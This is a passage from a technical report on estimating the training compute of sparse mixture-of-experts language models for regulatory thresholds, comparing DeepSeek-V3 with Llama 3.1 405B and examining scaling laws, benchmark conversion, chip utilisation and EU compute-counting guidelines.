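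DeepSeek-V3's attention share probably raises its loss very little. Tian and colleagues on the Ling team, some of whom also worked on the later paper, found nearly the same loss at any attention share from 20% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V3 lies within that range. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a clear minimum instead, but its depth can't be worked out from their published loss formula. The formula contains a constant of 13.7, which is higher than the loss of a model that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens (11.5). The Ling team's range is therefore the better guide for now.

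The division into experts affects the number of operations. Wan and colleagues note that 6 FLOP per active parameter is always too low because it leaves out the attention comparisons. The designs in their experiments needed 7 to 17. The best value fell as compute grew, to below 8 at larger budgets. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.7, counting an extra 28% for attention comparisons.

### What a forensic estimate should include

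The table below ranks the inputs by how far a mistake in each can move the compute estimate. It includes the inputs that determine the FLOP a developer actually used and those that determine the leverage used to convert a sparse model's benchmark scores into compute. Leverage figures come from the Ling team's formula unless the table gives another source.

| Rank | Input | Size of the effect | Visible in a release? |
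|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of training tokens | 36-fold range among published models with 8 billion parameters | No |
| 2 | Active parameters | 18-fold error for DeepSeek-V3 if one counts total parameters | Yes |
| 3 | Activation ratio | leverage of 2.4 at 25% and 11 at 0.8% | Yes, with the configuration file |
| 4 | Compute of the run, as an input to the leverage | 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22 | No |
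| 5 | Expert size | about 1.4 times, or 1.8 by Sarkar and colleagues' law | Yes |
| 6 | Underused experts | 1.5 times in the example above, with no direct measurement | Partly, by running the model |
| 7 | Attention comparisons | 1.3 times for DeepSeek-V3 | Partly, since the length of training texts is hidden |
| 8 | One active expert instead of several | worse, by an unpublished amount | Yes, with the configuration file |
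| 9 | Division between attention and experts | little effect on loss from 20% to 50% attention | Yes |
| 10 | Dropped tokens and balancing method | small with sensible settings | No |
| 11 | Shared experts, mixed expert sizes, a few dense layers | close to none | Yes |

Instead of correcting for each of the last three separately, an investigator can widen the error margin slightly. The first and fourth need evidence from outside the weights, such as the developer's account of the training run.

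## Do results from small training runs hold for large models and for benchmark scores?

Nearly all the leverage measurements so far come from runs of less than 10^21 FLOP, and they compare losses. An investigator usually has benchmark scores, from models that may have been trained with 10^24 FLOP or more. Applying the measured leverage to such a model assumes that the leverage holds at a scale thousands of times larger, and that models with equal loss get equal scores.

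### Does the advantage shrink or grow with scale?

Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the gain from routing always shrinks as models grow. If so, an investigator could ignore sparsity in the largest models. Krajewski and colleagues disputed that conclusion in 2024. According to Abnar and colleagues, Krajewski's team attributed the shrinking gain partly to the earlier study's fixed number of training tokens and fixed expert size. When they varied both, sparse models could beat dense ones at any compute budget.

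The joint law that Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted in 2025 reproduces both results. If every model trains on the same 9.7 billion tokens, the leverage of a matching model with 32 experts falls by about a fifth as the dense model grows from 170 million to 1.7 billion parameters. If each model instead trains on its own optimal number of tokens, the leverage rises from 2.8 to 3.3 as the dense run grows from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

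Tian and colleagues found that leverage grows faster with compute than the joint law predicts. In their formula, leverage at an activation ratio of 3.1% is proportional to C^0.10, so it rises by 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 9% under the joint law. Over the hundredfold range of compute that the Ling team studied, this difference compounds to a factor of only 1.3, but the gap widens with further extrapolation.

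Abnar and colleagues saw no significant change in the slope of loss against sparsity between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP. This is consistent with growing leverage. Dense models need ever more compute for each further reduction in loss, so leverage grows even if the gap in loss stays constant. By the dense part of the joint law, a sparse model whose loss is 0.1 lower than a dense model's has a leverage of about 2.5 at 10^20 FLOP and 4.1 at 10^22.

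*LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Lower activation ratios generally reduced the loss, and the benefit grew with compute, although at the smallest budgets the second-sparsest design slightly beat the sparsest. Some of the researchers work at Ant Group, as the Ling team does, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

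### The compute minimum

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues trained very small models, with about 10 and 20 million active parameters, and every sparse design did worse than the dense model with the same number of active parameters. They suspected too little training data was the cause, and in longer runs, with 20 and 5 times as many tokens, the sparse models did better than the dense ones.

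By the simple rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the losing runs used about 1 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^16 FLOP, and both of the longer runs used about 2.4 × 10^17. The minimum should therefore be around 10^17 FLOP. These figures are rough because the models consist mostly of vocabulary tables. The model with 10 million active parameters has only about 111,000 outside them.

The MIRI draft's lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is tens of thousands of times higher than the minimum, so no regulated model is likely to fall below it. The minimum does matter when fitting a leverage curve to tiny runs, since those would pull the estimate down. It also supports the idea that leverage grows with compute, at least at first, because leverage must rise from below 1 to above 1, but it doesn't show where that growth ends.

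### What theory predicts

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* approaches the question mathematically, by proving an upper limit on the error of a sparse model. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

error ≲ N^(−2β/d) + N/n + L · ℓ · k · log(eM/k) / n.

- N is the number of active parameters and n the number of training examples.
- d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, and β measures how smooth the function to be learned is.
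- L is the number of layers, ℓ the text length, M the number of experts in a layer and k the number each token uses.

The first term is the error from a model that is too small, and the second is the error from too little data. Both are the same as for a dense model with N parameters. The third term is the error added by routing, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. With DeepSeek-V3's settings, this term's numerator is about 8.5 million, compared with 37 billion active parameters in the second term.

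In this theory, adding experts therefore changes constants but not exponents. If dense loss falls as a · C^(−γ) and sparse loss as b · C^(−γ), the leverage is (a/b)^(1/γ) at every scale. For leverage to grow at the Ling team's rate, the sparse curve would have to be about 10% steeper than the dense one.

The mathematics can't rule that out, because an upper limit on the error doesn't show how well a model actually does. If the limit were the actual error, a sparse model would have almost no advantage over a dense one with the same active parameters, which contradicts every measurement above the compute minimum. The paper attributes the measured gains to factors that a worst-case analysis leaves out, such as experts that specialise. A second theorem allows the error to fall as M^(−2β/d) when experts are added, but only the lower of the two limits counts. With a few hundred experts and billions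 of active parameters, that is always the limit based on active parameters, unless the hidden constants are very unequal.

### An estimate for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 uses 9 of 257 experts in each sparse layer, with a granularity of 7, and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the Ling team's formula:

1. The activation ratio is 9/257 = 3.5%, so Â = 0.0350 + 0.0163 = 0.0513.
2. The logarithm of the compute is 24.52, so α = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 24.52 = −0.636.
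3. The granularity terms add up to −0.197.
4. The leverage is 0.0513^(−0.833) ≈ 11.9.

Multiplying by 3.3 × 10^24 gives a dense-equivalent compute of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 3.8 × 10^25.

The close match depends on choices that the formula leaves open and on extrapolating it far beyond the data it was fitted to. The table shows the results under other assumptions. The last two rows use the joint law for 32 full-sized experts with one active, an activation ratio of 3.1%.

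| Assumption | Leverage | Dense-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ling formula, C is DeepSeek-V3's full training compute | 11.9 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Ling formula, C leaves out the backward pass | 10.7 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Ling formula, C is the dense counterpart's compute | 15.5 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Ling formula, leverage stops growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 4.8 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Joint law, each model at its best number of tokens | about 4 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
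| Joint law, DeepSeek-V3's actual size, same text for both | about 2.5 | 8 × 10^24 |

The joint law's estimate is probably too low here, since its experts are larger than DeepSeek's. At an activation ratio of 3.1%, the Ling team's formula gives a gain of about 1.3 times from using a granularity of 7 instead of 2, which would raise the figure of 4 to between 5 and 6. The joint law also predicts that Llama 3.1 405B should have a loss roughly 4% lower than DeepSeek-V3's, but the actual gap in text prediction was about 1%.

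The Ling team chose budgets of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, with a few runs reaching twice the upper figure. DeepSeek-V3 took more than 5,000 times as much compute as the largest run. The team tested the formula on held-back data, but these were the points with a leverage above 6, so the test mainly checked whether the formula holds at higher leverage, not in larger runs.

Its Ling-mini-beta experiment was larger, but it can barely distinguish leverage that grows with compute from leverage that stays constant. If leverage had stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the formula would give 4.9 for that model. The measured leverage is between 5.4 and 7.1, depending on how operations are counted, and the small difference in loss between the two models could shift it by another 14% either way.

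### What the comparison with Llama can show

On MMLU and MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B, the leverage would be at least 11.5.

On plain text prediction, the order reverses, and Llama is ahead by 1.1%. Under the power law without a floor, a dense model that matched DeepSeek-V3's result would need 1.16 times less compute than Llama. Under the joint law, which has a floor, it would need about 1.7 times less. These two estimates put the leverage between 7 and 10. The leverage therefore depends on the measure, even before allowing for the two models' different training data.

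Release dates also matter, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later, in December. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, five months of progress would reduce it by a factor of 1.6, or 2.1 at the sixfold rate. Dividing 11.5 by these factors leaves 7.3 and 5.5, so a leverage well below 11.5 could also explain the result. This may overcorrect, since some of the yearly progress may itself come from sparse designs.

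A single dense model is also a shaky reference, as the fourfold spread in the estimates for DeepSeek-V2 showed.

Larger tests exist, but they don't isolate leverage:

- Zhu and colleagues used rules fitted to small runs to design a sparse diffusion model with 3 billion active parameters, which they trained on 23.5 trillion tokens. That is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. It came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size on several benchmarks with 65% as many training tokens. Since Qwen3's model is sparse as well, the result supports their design rules but doesn't measure an advantage over dense models.
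- Krajewski and colleagues extended fine-grained experts to models beyond 50 billion parameters in 2025. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* cites this as evidence that sparse models match or exceed dense ones at comparable or lower active compute, but gives no multiplier.
- Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, a model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. That is a ratio of 2.5.

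A proper test would require training a dense and a sparse model on the same data at the scale of DeepSeek-V3. If the formula is right, the dense model would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and few developers would use that much compute for a comparison. Until someone runs this test, a range of about 4 to 12 for DeepSeek-V3 is easier to defend than 11.9.

### From equal loss to equal scores

Abnar and colleagues tested whether dense and sparse models with the same loss also get the same scores. They gave their models a few worked examples of each task and then new questions. The tasks covered four areas:

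| Area | Tests | Did sparsity change the link between loss and score? |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | LAMBADA, HellaSwag, Winograd, Winogrande | No |
| Common sense | PIQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, COPA | No |
| World knowledge | TruthfulQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | No |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, CoQA, BoolQ | Yes, sparser models did worse |

This may be because a sparse model performs fewer operations per token when it answers. In reading comprehension, the model must work on a passage it has just been given, so stored knowledge helps less. Abnar and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, and they warn that the effect may fade in larger models, which have more active parameters.

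If the effect is real, an investigator who used reading tests would give a lower estimate of a sparse model's training compute than one who used tests of general knowledge. The error from sparsity would be smaller, because the sparse model has less of an advantage on reading tests.

The Ling team's comparison suggests the opposite. Its two models had nearly the same loss, but the sparse one did better on both RACE tests, which also measure reading comprehension. The table gives these and some of the other results, in percent.

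| Benchmark | Dense model, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-middle (reading) | 73.4 | 75.6 | +2.2 |
| RACE-high (reading) | 65.0 | 67.6 | +2.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.1 | 53.1 | +2.0 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 68.6 | 75.2 | +6.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 63.6 | 60.6 | −3.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.2 | 58.0 | −1.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.7 | 29.8 | +6.1 |
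| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 | −12.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.7 | 35.4 | +3.7 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 | +16.4 |

Ling-mini-beta led on 25 of the 34 benchmarks, and the two models were within 3 points of each other on 26 of the 34. Some of the larger gaps look unreliable. HumanEval-Plus uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, so a model should not score 16 points higher on it. The team probably ran the two tests differently. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3.7-point gap is a difference of six problems.

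Abnar and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and found that sparse models gained more from it than dense models. The extra tokens add operations at inference, which fits the idea that sparse models perform too few operations per token. But the study compared models with similar numbers of active parameters, not equal loss. A sparse model stores more weights than a dense model with the same number of active parameters and usually has a lower loss, so it may have gained more because it was the better model.

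In very small models, benchmark scores may not reflect a difference in loss. *Slicing and Dicing* reports that the sparse model with 50 million active parameters had a loss 0.32 higher than the dense model's on general text, but only 0.03 higher on the downstream tasks, where the spread between runs was around 0.2. With larger compute budgets, accuracy on HellaSwag did follow the loss.

### Does factual recall follow total or active parameters?

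A sparse model has far more parameters than it uses on any one token, so it might recall more facts than its training compute would suggest. If recall depended on total parameters, estimates based on knowledge tests would overstate a sparse model's training compute more than estimates based on reasoning tests.

Abnar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues that supports part of this idea. As the number of experts grew, sparse models improved efficiently on memorisation, but their reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. This comparison favours the dense models. A dense model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would use 18 times as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3 does, so it ought to reason better. The finding doesn't show how sparse and dense models compare at equal training compute, which is what an investigator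 needs to know.

The Ling pair offers a rough check. Ling-mini-beta has 2.9 times as many total parameters as the dense model but only a seventh of the active ones. It should have scored far lower on knowledge tests if knowledge depended only on active parameters, and well above the dense model if it depended only on total parameters. Their averages for professional knowledge were 44.7 and 44.0. Knowledge seems to have followed the loss, as it did for Abnar and colleagues. But most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they mix recall with reasoning and reward good guesses. Questions about obscure facts, without answer options, would distinguish the two explanations better.

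### Compute spent on answering

Scores also depend on how long a model may work on each question. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute. In their main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual and could submit answers repeatedly. The gains from the larger token budgets, averaged over the models, were very uneven:

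| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied by 10 or 11 points from model to model. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first submission on all five benchmarks.

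Unequal testing budgets can distort an investigator's estimate of training compute as much as sparsity does. On GPQA Diamond, a gain of 12 points corresponds to about ten times the training compute. If a similar rate held for Humanity's Last Exam, testing the unknown model with a generous budget and the baseline models with a small one would inflate the estimate tenfold.

A sparse model can process the same number of tokens as a dense one with far fewer operations. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 × 10^10 FLOP to process a token and Llama 3.1 405B about 8 × 10^11. With the same number of operations, DeepSeek-V3 could therefore process 11 times as many tokens as Llama. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in tokens raised scores by nearly 12 points on average, so a sparse model's leverage would look larger in a test that fixes operations than in one that fixes tokens.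 McFadyen and colleagues could not test whether sparse models use extra tokens better than dense ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the designs of the models they tested.

### Is the leverage one number?

For a broad average of benchmarks, a single leverage figure is a fair approximation. Ling-mini-beta averaged 1.5 points more than the dense model. If ten times the compute adds 12 points, as on GPQA Diamond, that advantage is equivalent to 1.3 times the compute, which would raise the leverage from 7.1 to about 9.5.

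The same conversion gives a much wider range for individual benchmarks. A gap of 3 points changes the leverage by a factor of 1.8, so most of the 34 tests would give values between about 4 and 13. BBH would give 0.7, which would imply that sparsity wasted compute, and HumanEval-Plus would give more than 160. The true conversion rate differs from test to test, but no plausible rate would bring these two values close together. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell how much of the spread comes from sparsity and how much from chance or test settings.

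An investigator should therefore apply a leverage only to capability measured over many benchmarks, with the same token budget for every model. The investigator should also estimate compute separately from reading comprehension scores. If that estimate is much lower than the estimates from other tests, the model may be sparse, but the RACE results show that sparse models do not always produce this gap.

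## Does a sparse run use as little hardware as its operation count suggests?

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are in use, measure what a developer pays for. Their link to training compute is the formula behind hardware-based estimates:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Peak speed is the highest number of operations per second a chip can perform, according to its data sheet. Real runs fall well short of it because chips wait for data from their own memory and from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 20% to 60%.

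A developer running 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, since each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The run would perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^24 at 60%, so the same number of chip-hours can produce a total below or above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If sparse models had lower utilisation than dense ones, they would save less hardware than their FLOP counts suggest.

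### Where sparse runs lose chip time

The experts of a large model do not fit on one chip. For each token, the program sends a vector to the chips that hold the chosen experts and collects the results, then repeats the exchange in the backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, 58 sparse layers and 8 routed experts per token. If all those experts were on other chips, each token would generate about 27 megabytes of traffic in 16-bit format. At the roughly 1,500 tokens per second that each chip processed, that would be 41 gigabytes per second. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), each chip has one network card for traffic between servers, which runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Some of the traffic stays inside a server, where links are faster, but the network has little capacity to spare.

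Memory is a second constraint, because the chips must also store the inactive parameters. A common training setup needs about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages that guide its updates. A model with 250 billion total parameters then needs 3.5 terabytes, which fills 20 of Nvidia's B200 chips before they hold any training data. The 8.5 billion parameters active for one token would fit on a single chip. Spreading the model over more chips adds traffic between them. Developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again in the backward pass, which takes chip time but does not count toward the required FLOP.

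Experts also split the work into small matrix multiplications, which chips run less efficiently than large ones. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time, a dense layer handles them all in one multiplication. With 96 experts and two active per token, the average expert receives only 171 tokens. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overestimate its speed by up to ten times. An uneven router slows the run further, because the other chips wait for the one with the busiest experts.

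### MOSAIC

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon built MOSAIC, which combines their scaling law for sparse models with a model of the hardware. They fitted the scaling law to about 150 training runs. The hardware model predicts utilisation from a design and its layout across the chips. On test runs with up to 18 billion active parameters, MOSAIC's predictions were off by 9% to 13% on average.

Their first example compares designs that are all trained with 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Loss is lowest at the sparsest setting their data support, where 98.5% of all parameters are inactive for any given token. They then asked which of these runs four servers with eight B200 chips each could finish in five days. At a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the servers could do at most 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, so a run needs a utilisation of at least 10.6%. Designs with more than 96% of their parameters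 inactive fall below that and cannot finish in time.

When MOSAIC lets every design train on as many tokens as the servers can process in five days, a less sparse design has the lowest predicted loss, 0.031 nats (the usual unit of loss) below that of the sparsest. Both losses come from the fitted scaling law, not from measurements. By the dense scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, a dense model would need about 1.5 times as much compute to lower its loss by that much.

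In a larger calculation, for 256 chips running for 20 days, the best design has 14.5 billion active parameters, and 95.6% of its parameters are inactive. It performs 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP at a predicted utilisation of only 12.4%. A design with fewer, larger experts would perform 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP on the same chips but end with a higher loss. Across different budgets, the best share of inactive parameters stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3 at 94.5%. Hardware limits therefore favour very sparse models over extremely sparse ones. The study gives no reason to return to dense models, but its search excluded designs with less than 70% of parameters inactive, so it did not test them.

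On 512 chips, the sparsest design is predicted to need 1.70 times as much chip time per FLOP as the least sparse one. Dividing the experts more finely at a fixed sparsity is predicted to multiply chip time per FLOP by up to 2.66.

Sarkar and colleagues trained four models on real hardware to test the predictions. They reported the utilisation they measured only relative to the best of the four.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Granularity | Predicted utilisation | Measured, relative to the best |
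|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 128 | 4 | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 128 | 8 | 11.6% | 0.69 |
| 66 billion (granularity 4) | 8.5 billion | 32 | 4 | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| 66 billion (granularity 2) | 7.3 billion | 32 | 2 | 23.3% | 1.00 |

The predicted order was right. Of the two largest models, the 126-billion model had the lower loss for the same FLOP over much of the run. The 250-billion model overtook it much earlier when they were compared by hardware time, because its utilisation was about 1.2 times as high. The two curves were so close that Sarkar and colleagues call the result a tendency. The result also concerns expert size, since the 250-billion model is the sparser of the two.

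The first and third rows better isolate the effect of inactive parameters on chip time, because the two models have the same depth, active parameters and expert size, but one has four times as many experts. The hardware model predicted that the extra experts would raise chip time per FLOP by 56%, but the actual increase was about 8%. Sarkar and colleagues describe their training software as fairly basic and say that better software could change the best expert size. The choice of layout alone changed the same model's measured utilisation by a factor of up to 3.1, so engineering can matter more than sparsity.

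### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on real chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million H800-hours for the whole run, including 2.664 million for the main training phase. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, which is plausible because it amounts to 78 days on the 16,384 chips that Erben and colleagues cite. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips and weaker 64-bit arithmetic, so both should have the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

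| | DeepSeek-V3, main training phase | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million |
| Most FLOP the chips could do in 16-bit | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| FLOP required | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 35% |

The sparse run took 11.5 times fewer FLOP and 11.6 times fewer chip-hours, so it reduced operations and hardware use by about the same factor. Including attention comparisons in the operation count would raise calculated utilisation to 44% for DeepSeek-V3 and 37% for Llama.

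DeepSeek worked hard to keep its hardware use close to what the operation count suggests. Its training program sends data between experts while the chips compute something else, so most of the traffic doesn't delay training. It also avoids a common way of splitting single layers across chips, because the H800's links are too slow for it.

DeepSeek also trained partly in 8-bit format, and chips perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, its utilisation would be 17%, half of Llama's. Because some of the work stayed in more precise formats, the appropriate figure is between the 8-bit and 16-bit ones. Lower precision may therefore have offset a real loss of utilisation from sparsity, and one pair of runs is not enough to separate the two effects.

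Huawei's sparse models show how much utilisation depends on engineering. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% utilisation on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, after work to reduce expert traffic and memory use. For a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar changes raised utilisation by 35% in relative terms. The team also spread the experts over only two chips at a time to reduce traffic, and its grouped design cut the imbalance between chips by more than half.

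### What the European rules count

Besides its threshold for systemic risk, the European Union has a lower one, also in FLOP. A model trained with more than 10^23 generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, audio, images or video, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out in July 2025, shortly before the obligations took effect. In an annex on training compute, the European Commission (2025) allows developers any method of estimation, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% and document their assumptions. It describes two:

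- The hardware-based approach uses the formula for chips, peak speed, time and utilisation.
- The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes during training by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward.

The annex has no formula for sparse models. Its approximation, 6 × total parameters × training tokens, applies only to "some dense" language models. A developer of a sparse model has to use the general rule, which counts the operations in a full pass and so leaves out inactive experts. The two methods can give very different counts, as they do for DeepSeek-V3.

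| Method | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3's main training phase |
|---|---|
| Dense formula, applied by mistake with total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Same formula with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Active parameters plus attention comparisons | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours, 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 9.5 × 10^24 |

The model exceeds 10^25 operations only if the dense formula is mistakenly applied. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. With the 8-bit peak, that figure brings the estimate close to the threshold, although the model performed less than half that many operations. The guidelines, like Epoch AI's database, count every operation equally whatever its precision. Combining an 8-bit peak with a utilisation figure typical of 16-bit runs risks overestimating the count.

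Recomputation can also inflate the estimate. The guidelines exclude it, as does Sarkar and colleagues' definition of utilisation, but a developer who measures how busy the chips are will include it. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the operations per weight and token from 6 to 8, which makes the estimate a third too high, more than the 30% margin allows. Sparse runs that are short of memory are more likely to have this problem.

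Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent official policy. For sparse models, they count only active parameters. They recommend the hardware-based approach to regulators because it is simple, works for any training method and reveals less about a developer's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because hardware estimates usually involve a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues say the hardware-based approach "naturally" accounts for inactive experts, but this is true only if the developer measured that run's utilisation. For MOSAIC's design, where utilisation is 12.4%, assuming 40% would make the estimate 3.2 times too high.

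The two documents also differ on models built from existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. By default they would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, though they acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should count the compute used to train all the combined weights, which would give 10^26 FLOP. The total for an upcycled model would likewise include the compute used to train the original dense model.

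### A limit in FLOP and a limit in chip-hours

A limit in FLOP lets a sparse developer keep the whole efficiency leverage. A limit in chip-hours reduces it by the ratio of the two utilisations:

leverage per chip-hour = efficiency leverage × sparse utilisation / dense utilisation.

At 35% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 800,000 H100-hours. The table compares limits set at these two values, assuming an efficiency leverage of 7. The third row applies the 1.70-times penalty that MOSAIC predicts, and the last row uses the 12.4% from MOSAIC's larger example.

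| Model | Utilisation | Dense-equivalent compute under the FLOP limit | Chip-hours used | Dense-equivalent compute under the chip-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 35% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.8 million | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Sparse, no penalty | 35% | 7 × 10^24 | 0.8 million | 7 × 10^24 |
| Sparse, 1.70 times the chip time per FLOP | 21% | 7 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Sparse, very low utilisation | 12.4% | 7 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | 2.5 × 10^24 |

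Even in the last row, the sparse developer gets 2.5 times as much out of the permitted hardware as the dense developer. The advantage would disappear only if the sparse run's utilisation fell to 5%, a seventh of the dense figure.

The two limits would also push developers towards different designs. Under a FLOP limit, wasted chip time costs money but doesn't count towards the limit, so a developer with plenty of chips would choose the sparsest model that still lowers the loss. A chip-hour limit would favour the less extreme designs that MOSAIC selects.

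Chip-hour limits also have weaknesses. A B200 performs 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the limit would have to name a reference chip. Training in 8-bit could nearly double the operations a developer can run within the limit. Better software would also allow more training, and a utilisation gain like the one in *Pangu Pro MoE* would allow 35% more. Chip type, precision and utilisation don't change how much training a FLOP limit allows, provided it counts every operation equally.

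Inspectors are more likely to see chips and power use than operations. If they assumed 35% utilisation for a sparse run that reached 12.4%, they would overestimate its FLOP by a factor of 2.8. Comparing a sparse model's benchmark scores with a dense model's also overestimates its training compute, so the two estimates could agree and both be wrong. Chip-hours still set a firm upper limit. If DeepSeek declared its chip-hours accurately, its chips could not have performed more than 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit during the main training phase, or about 1.9 × 10^25 in 8-bit. That rules out the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested by comparing its scores with those of Llama 3.1 405B.

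## Are separate baselines needed for dense and sparse models?

An investigator with a mix of dense and sparse models can fit one curve to all of them or a separate curve to each kind. The investigator can also convert every sparse model's compute to its dense equivalent and then fit a single curve, or fit a curve only to recent models of similar efficiency, as Epoch AI does.

### The four designs

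| Design | Data it needs | Error that remains | If the suspect model's architecture is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled curve | Scores and FLOP | Depends on the share of sparse models | One figure, biased towards the commoner kind |
| Two curves | Also which models are sparse, and enough of both kinds at every level of capability | Sparse models differ in leverage, and dense models are scarce near the frontier | Two figures, a factor of the leverage apart |
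| One curve in dense-equivalent compute | Also each sparse model's activation ratio and expert size, and a leverage formula | Errors in the formula, which partly cancel | One dense-equivalent figure, which is an upper estimate |
| Recent models of similar efficiency | Also release dates and some measure of efficiency | Differences between developers | One figure for a typical recent model |

The pooled curve has the fewest data requirements. If 15 of 16 models in a collection are sparse and the leverage is 7, the curve overestimates a sparse model's compute by only 13% but underestimates a dense model's by a factor of 6.2. A curve fitted to such a collection works well when the model under investigation is sparse, but it would miss a large dense run.

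Fitting separate curves to dense and sparse models removes that bias but does not account for differences among sparse models. By the Ling team's formula, a model with 25% of its experts active has a leverage of 2.4 at 10^22 FLOP, and one with 3.5% active has a leverage of 6.9. A sparse curve fitted to models with 3.5% active would underestimate the compute of a model with 25% active by a factor of nearly three.

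The dense-equivalent design takes four steps:

1. Multiply each sparse model's FLOP by its own leverage.
2. Fit one curve to these figures and the dense models' FLOP.
3. Read the suspect's dense-equivalent compute off the curve.
4. Divide by the suspect's leverage, or by 1 if it is dense.

An error in the leverage formula can partly or fully cancel out. Suppose the formula gives 11 for every sparse model when the correct value is 5, and the collection is entirely sparse. Step 1 makes every figure 2.2 times too high, and step 4 divides by a number that is also 2.2 times too high, so the estimate for a sparse suspect is correct. Step 4 doesn't divide the estimate for a dense suspect, so that estimate stays 2.2 times too high. If half the collection is dense, estimates are too low by a factor of about 1.5 for sparse suspects and too high by the same factor for dense ones.

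In the last design, the investigator can calculate each baseline model's efficiency from its score and compute. The suspect's compute is unknown, so the investigator has to guess its efficiency from its release date and developer. Epoch AI records how it estimated each figure in its database, so an investigator can at least remove the entries that came from benchmark scores.

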